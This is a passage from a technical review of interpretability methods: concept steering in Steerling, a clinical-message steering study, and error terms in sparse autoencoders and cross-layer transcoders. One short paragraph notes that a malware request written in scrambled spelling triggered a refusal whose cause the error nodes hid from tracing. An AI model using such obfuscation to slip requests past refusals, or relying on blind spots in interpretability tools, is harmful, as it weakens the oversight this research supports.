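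Suppressing a concept has a similar problem. The method in the 2026 paper subtracts the concept's vector from the hidden state and lowers the scores of all the words that the vector promotes. The second step can keep words about landlords out of a text whether or not the "landlord" concept produced them. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs looked up which concepts had contributed to harmful outputs, such as instructions for explosive devices, and then suppressed those concepts. If the harmful text disappears, the suppression has worked, but that alone doesn't prove that the text came from those concepts.

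### An independent test on clinical messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing known concepts could fix Steerling's mistakes. They gave the model 400 patient messages and asked it to identify those that needed action, such as a call to a doctor or an ambulance. Physicians had decided the right answers. Half of the messages were real, and a physician wrote the other half for the study.

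The main results come from the written messages. Of the 132 that described a hazard, Steerling detected 47 and missed 85. For each message, Basu and colleagues chose the 20 known concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving that message out of the calculation. They overwrote those activations inside the concept module and reran the model. As a control, they did the same with random concepts.

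| Change to 20 known concepts | Misses corrected (of 85) | Correct detections spoiled (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts set to 0 | 17 (20%) | 25 (53%) |
| Hazard-related concepts set to a high value seen in detected cases | 19 (22%) | 24 (51%) |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 (31%) | 29 (62%) |

Changing the hazard-related concepts did more harm than good, and the effect was statistically indistinguishable from changing random concepts (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues suggest that most of the model's information bypasses the known concepts. That would fit the behaviour of other models with a residual channel, and Steerling's published figures do not rule it out.

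But their main evidence for this explanation, that 99.92% of the known activations were below 0.01, is weak. With 33,732 concepts, the remaining 0.08% still amounts to about 27 active concepts per message, and few texts involve more than a few dozen. The labels and the 32-concept limit should produce sparse activations anyway, and sparsity doesn't measure how much the active concepts contribute.

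Random variation could explain much of the result. Steerling's original answers used random sampling, and the paper specifies non-random decoding only for experiments on another model. If each steered answer had been a fresh draw with the original detection rate of 36%, steering would have appeared to correct about 30 misses and spoil about 30 detections. The random-concept control came close, correcting 26 misses and spoiling 29 detections. Running the unchanged model again with a different random seed would have shown how many answers change without any intervention.

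Steerling was also barely able to do the task. It flagged 36% of the written hazards and 24% of the harmless messages, a difference small enough to be chance. The tested version had no instruction tuning, so it may not have been able to follow the prompt. A program scored the answers by searching for phrases such as "call your doctor", so a change of wording alone could count as a correction or a spoiled detection. An improved version of the program counted 62 detected hazards across all 400 messages, up from 51.

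The changes were unlike a clinician's correction because Basu and colleagues picked concepts by their statistics, without checking whether the names fitted the message or whether the activations were wrong. Setting a hazard-related concept to zero may remove true information. They also overwrote activations inside the module, whereas Guide Labs had trained the model to respond to vectors injected earlier. If the software recalculates the leftover, ε, after an overwrite, the change cancels out completely. Basu and colleagues don't say whether the software does this.

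An intervention in another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, worked better on the same messages. Basu and colleagues shifted the model's hidden state in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of 79 misses and lost only 4 of 65 detections. Applying that method to Steerling and measuring how much of the shift passed through the known concepts would test the bypass explanation more directly than counting small activations.

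## Error terms in sparse-dictionary replacement models compared with trained residuals

Steerling was trained with named concepts. Most language models have no named parts, so researchers look for them after training by fitting a sparse dictionary to the network. The dictionary never accounts for everything the network computes, and the remainder is called the error term. Like Steerling's leftover channel or a CBM's residual, the error term has no named concepts and affects the output alongside the named parts. But it exists because the dictionary describes the network imperfectly, whereas designers add a residual to improve accuracy.

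### How a sparse dictionary divides an activation

A sparse dictionary writes an activation x, the list of numbers at some point in the network, as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how active it is. Only a few features are active for any one input, which makes the sum sparse. The vector b is constant, and the error term ε is whatever the rest of the sum misses. Like the sum of Steerling's three channels, this sum is exact by definition, however bad the dictionary is. Researchers name the features later by reading the texts that activate them.

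The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that computes the values fᵢ from x. Training a basic SAE minimises the squared length of ε plus λ times the sum of the fᵢ, which are never negative.

The λ penalty switches off most features, but it also shrinks the active ones. Suppose x contains a single feature in the amount a. Training then minimises

(a − f)² + λf,

which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. If a is 5 and λ is 1, the feature's value is 4.5, and the error term contains the other 0.5. Some duplication of named features is therefore built into this kind of dictionary. In 2026, Cui, Zhang and colleagues showed mathematically that standard SAEs generally shrink features or lose them altogether, unless the true features are extremely sparse.

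### Circuits with errors as nodes

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) fitted SAEs throughout Pythia-70M, a small language model. They covered the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, and the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. The residual stream is unrelated to residual channels. The SAEs' errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations.

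In "Sparse Feature Circuits", Marks et al. studied how a language model makes a verb agree with its subject, treating every feature and every error term as a node in one graph. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". A node's effect is how far the model shifts from "is" to "are" when only that node's value is copied from the plural input into the singular one. They estimated these effects with gradients and kept the nodes with large effects, which together form a circuit.

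A circuit's faithfulness is

[m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)],

where m is the model's preference for the right verb form, and every node outside the circuit keeps its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half of it. But these small circuits included error terms. Removing the errors of the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention layers and MLPs did less damage.

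Removing a few features also destroyed the behaviour, even with all the errors left in place. If the errors had contained a usable copy of the subject's number, the language model could have produced the correct verb without those features. By contrast, the output of the hybrid bird model that Zabounidis and colleagues trained without a penalty hardly changed when the model received another bird's concepts. In the language model, errors in early layers probably help to compute the later-layer features that determine the verb, which would explain why removing either the errors or the features destroys the behaviour.

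### A replacement model with and without its errors

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced a network's MLP outputs with predictions from a dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the network's state at one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The network with these substitutions is called a replacement model.

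The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

Without error terms, the 18-layer replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only fairly hard prompts, on which the original model's prediction was correct but had less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The errors compound because each layer works from the imperfect output of the layers before it.

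A *local* replacement model, built to study a single prompt, adds the error measured on that prompt to each MLP output as a constant and keeps the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed. Its activations and outputs then match the original model's exactly. This match is no evidence that the two models work the same way, because the constants would produce it for any dictionary.

A more informative measure is how much of the output the features explain. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of the influences between nodes and compute two scores from it. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or prompt tokens instead of errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.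 A graph for the same prompt, made with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

The replacement score is lower because errors enter at every step. If 80% of the input at each step is explained, 64% of the influence is explained after two steps and 51% after three. On another prompt, the average path through the graph had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Those lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, close to the reported values, so the cross-layer design seems to gain mainly from shorter paths.

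Error terms sometimes hide everything a researcher wants to explain. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Error nodes have no inputs in the graph, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. With a CBM's residual, unfamiliar inputs can make the decision itself worse, as in leakage poisoning, whereas error nodes affect only the explanation because the original network runs unchanged.

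### What the errors contain

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction raised a language model's loss more than a random change of the same size did. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes later experiments that instead moved the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. With this baseline, the gap disappeared. Most random directions probably have little effect on a network, whereas differences between real activations follow directions that it uses. If so, the reconstruction errors aren't unusually harmful, but they do contain information relevant to the network's computation.

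Engels and colleagues then tried to predict the error from the activation with a linear formula. Using SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, they fitted the formula on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. Depending on the SAE, it explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error vector and 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Shrinkage accounts for part of this predictability. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, even though these newer SAEs avoid the simple penalty on feature values. But the predicted error pointed in a clearly different direction from the activation, so it was not just a scaled-down copy of the activation.

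In the middle layers studied most closely, wider dictionaries reduced the predictable part of the error, while the unpredictable part stayed about the same size. The predictable part probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. The unpredictable part seems different in kind. A new SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and it learned features that were about five points less interpretable.

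When Engels and colleagues added either the predictable or the unpredictable part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't prove that the unpredictable part contains features of the network, because an SAE can introduce its own distortions, and adding back the matching piece of the error cancels them.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a write-up of an AI Safety Camp project, gives evidence that at least some of the content in the error terms is real. It repeats the verb-agreement task on Gemma 2 2B, with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Moving an error term from a singular sentence into a plural one, or the reverse, pushed the model towards the other verb form. There is no obvious reason why an error that only cancelled distortions would have this effect.

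The researchers then replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word before the verb with their average values, in every layer except the final two. Faithfulness fell to 0.13. Restoring the original values of about 25 features around layers 18 and 19 raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85. This is consistent with early errors helping to compute later features, but doesn't prove it, because those features may determine the verb even if the errors also act by other routes. The researchers suggest that the errors might contain, among other things, half-computed features, features that the SAEs missed, and near-duplicates of known features.

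Their work also shows that faithfulness scores are fragile. When they removed sentences where the model had only a weak preference between verbs, the score of one circuit of about 1,000 nodes fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The formula divides by the model's preference, so sentences where it is close to zero can produce extreme values that dominate the average.

The boundary between features and error isn't fixed either. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from different random starting points. On a small arithmetic model, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but the dictionaries' features kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. If training stops early, two dictionaries can leave errors of similar size but contain different features. One way to avoid this problem is to explain the network through its own neurons, which leave no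 error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits are also sparse when described in neurons. However, Marks and colleagues had earlier found neurons much harder to interpret than SAE features.

### Residual and error term compared

| | Residual in a hybrid CBM | Error term of a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| When it arises | While the model is trained | When someone describes a finished network |
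| What training rewards | Using the residual to predict the label | Making the error small |
| When someone edits a named part | Stays fixed | Stays fixed at that point; later errors depend on the method |
| Copies of named parts | Possible, with no penalty in ordinary training | Possible, but they increase the reconstruction loss |
| Effect of removal | Often near-chance accuracy, unless training prepared the model | From little effect to losing the behaviour |

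Unlike an ordinary hybrid's training loss, an SAE's penalizes every copy of a feature left in the error, so these copies should be faint except where the dictionary misses a feature entirely.

Copies also distort edits in opposite directions in the two kinds of model. When a CBM misses a concept, a copy in the residual repeats the mistake, so correcting the concept does too little. A dictionary's error term contains what the dictionary missed, so correcting a feature can count it twice. Suppose the network represents "plural" with strength 5, but the dictionary gives that feature a value of 0. The error term then contains the missing 5, and if a person sets the feature to 5 without changing the error term, the network receives 10. This happens only when the dictionary misstates what the network represents. If the network has not detected the plural, the error term contains no such copy and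 the edit adds the right amount.

SAE error terms may also become more like trained residuals. Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small dense side channel for directions that a sparse sum captures badly. The SAE would then be trained to use an unnamed channel, as a hybrid CBM is, and that channel might carry information that named features could have carried.

### An edited classifier and a concept bottleneck

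In one experiment, Marks and colleagues compared feature edits directly with a concept bottleneck. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use gender instead of profession.

SHIFT found 67 features that influenced the classifier. A person inspected them and judged 55 irrelevant to the profession, and the researchers switched those off while leaving the rest of each activation in place. For comparison, they trained a concept bottleneck probe, whose only inputs are how strongly the model's internal state matches each concept in a list. The table gives percent accuracy on a balanced test set. A classifier that ignores gender should match the gender labels about 50% of the time.

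| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retraining result is the most informative about the error terms. Retraining used the original data, in which gender predicts profession perfectly, and the original classifier had relied more on gender than on profession. A strong copy of gender in the error terms would probably have led the retrained classifier to rely on gender again, but its dependence on gender fell slightly. The error terms could still have contained a weaker copy, since profession also predicted every training label.

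The probe has no residual and no error term, yet it depended more on gender than the edited classifier did. Its concept scores are continuous, so they may have leaked information about gender, as the units of an ordinary CBM can.

### Edits in the replacement model and in the real network

A local replacement model matches the original model on the unedited prompt, but their outputs can differ after an edit. Suppose a later MLP outputs 10 and the dictionary predicts 8, so the error is 2. After someone edits an earlier feature, the real MLP outputs 4 and the dictionary predicts 5. The replacement model still adds the old error of 2 and gets 7, although the actual error is now −1.

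Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the replacement model responds to changes as the original model does by making the same changes in both and comparing the effects downstream. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better but were no more faithful on this test, and they matched the size of the effects less well. A smaller error term therefore doesn't guarantee that the effects of edits in the replacement model predict their effects in the original.

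The researchers therefore test important claims in the real network. They change a feature, hold the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, and let the later layers respond. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Some agreement is built in, because the set-up nearly guarantees the direct effect of one feature on the next. The predicted indirect effects are the real test. In the case studies, the researchers usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect, which makes the tests more likely to succeed.

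Setting a feature to zero often didn't change the output, so the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its original value. They say this was necessary because their interventions capture only part of a mechanism. The missing parts could include copies of the concept in the error terms and other features with similar roles. As in Sun and colleagues' steering tests, success at such extreme values doesn't show that the feature is the main place the model represents the concept.

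One advantage of the real network over an ordinary hybrid CBM is that its later layers recompute their activations after an edit, so information that had been in their error terms can also change. Marcou and colleagues had to train their residual to respond to corrections, whereas the real network's later layers respond without additional training.

### Single-meaning features and localised concepts

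Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation formalises monosemanticity, a central aim of work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Localisation requires a concept's information about the label to stay in the part that a correction overwrites, and monosemanticity means that each feature responds to a single concept. On this view, steering with such a feature is a case of benign leakage, because the unnamed information stays in the model and does no harm. The paper discusses this analogy but does not test it.

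Sufficiency, the other half of benign leakage, fits well. As long as the error term is kept, the features and the error add up to the original activation, so no information is missing.

Localisation fits less well, because monosemanticity concerns what a feature responds to, while localisation also depends on what the rest of the activation contains. A "sports" feature might be monosemantic, active only in texts about sports, while the error term holds a tenth of the same signal. If nothing obscures this faint copy, the feature's exact value can be calculated from it. The feature then adds no information and fails localisation completely, even though switching it off removes nine tenths of the signal.

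A concept can also be spread over many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and the features became narrower as the dictionary grew. Each may have a single, specific meaning, but "say 'during'" cannot be edited as a whole through any one of them. The researchers therefore group related features by hand and edit the group.

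The verb-agreement experiments support the analogy better, since removing a few features destroyed the behaviour despite the error terms. The analogy therefore holds for some concepts, but a feature's meaning isn't enough to establish that its concept is localised. That requires editing the feature and checking what the network still does.

### Applying the tests for concept bottlenecks

Several tests from the CBM literature have close counterparts for error terms, although the two fields use different names for them.

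| CBM measure | Version for error terms | Has anyone done it? |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-only mode | Run the model on features alone | Yes, in both main cases |
| Agreement between modes | Compare the top token with and without errors | In effect, with 50% agreement |
| Residual swap | Insert an error term from another prompt | Yes, for paired sentences |
| Correction curve | Set more and more features to their true values | In part: features restored to their original values, with errors removed |
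| Shared information | Predict the features from the error | Only related measurements |
| Corrected-concept loss | Train the later layers on edited features | Not in the studies described here |

The 50% figure is close to Debot and Marra's agreement score, but it covers only difficult prompts and comes from replacing every MLP at once. Removing the errors of one layer at a time would show where the model depends on them most.

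It is hard to measure how much information the error shares with the SAE's reconstruction. Engels and colleagues found that in one SAE, the reconstruction linearly predicts about half of the unpredictable error. They caution that this result may be misleading, because the error is by definition the activation minus the reconstruction. The accuracy of a classifier trained to recognise a named feature's concept from the error alone would be easier to interpret, especially for concepts with independent labels, such as whether the subject is plural.

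A correction curve requires true values, which most dictionary features lack, but grammar can again supply them. An experimenter could collect sentences in which the model misjudges the number of the subject, set the relevant features to the right values one by one, and record how often the verb becomes correct. Comparing the results with frozen errors to those in the real network would show how much the errors limit corrections. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects of features and error nodes and lets users set features to any value, so the experiment would need little new software.
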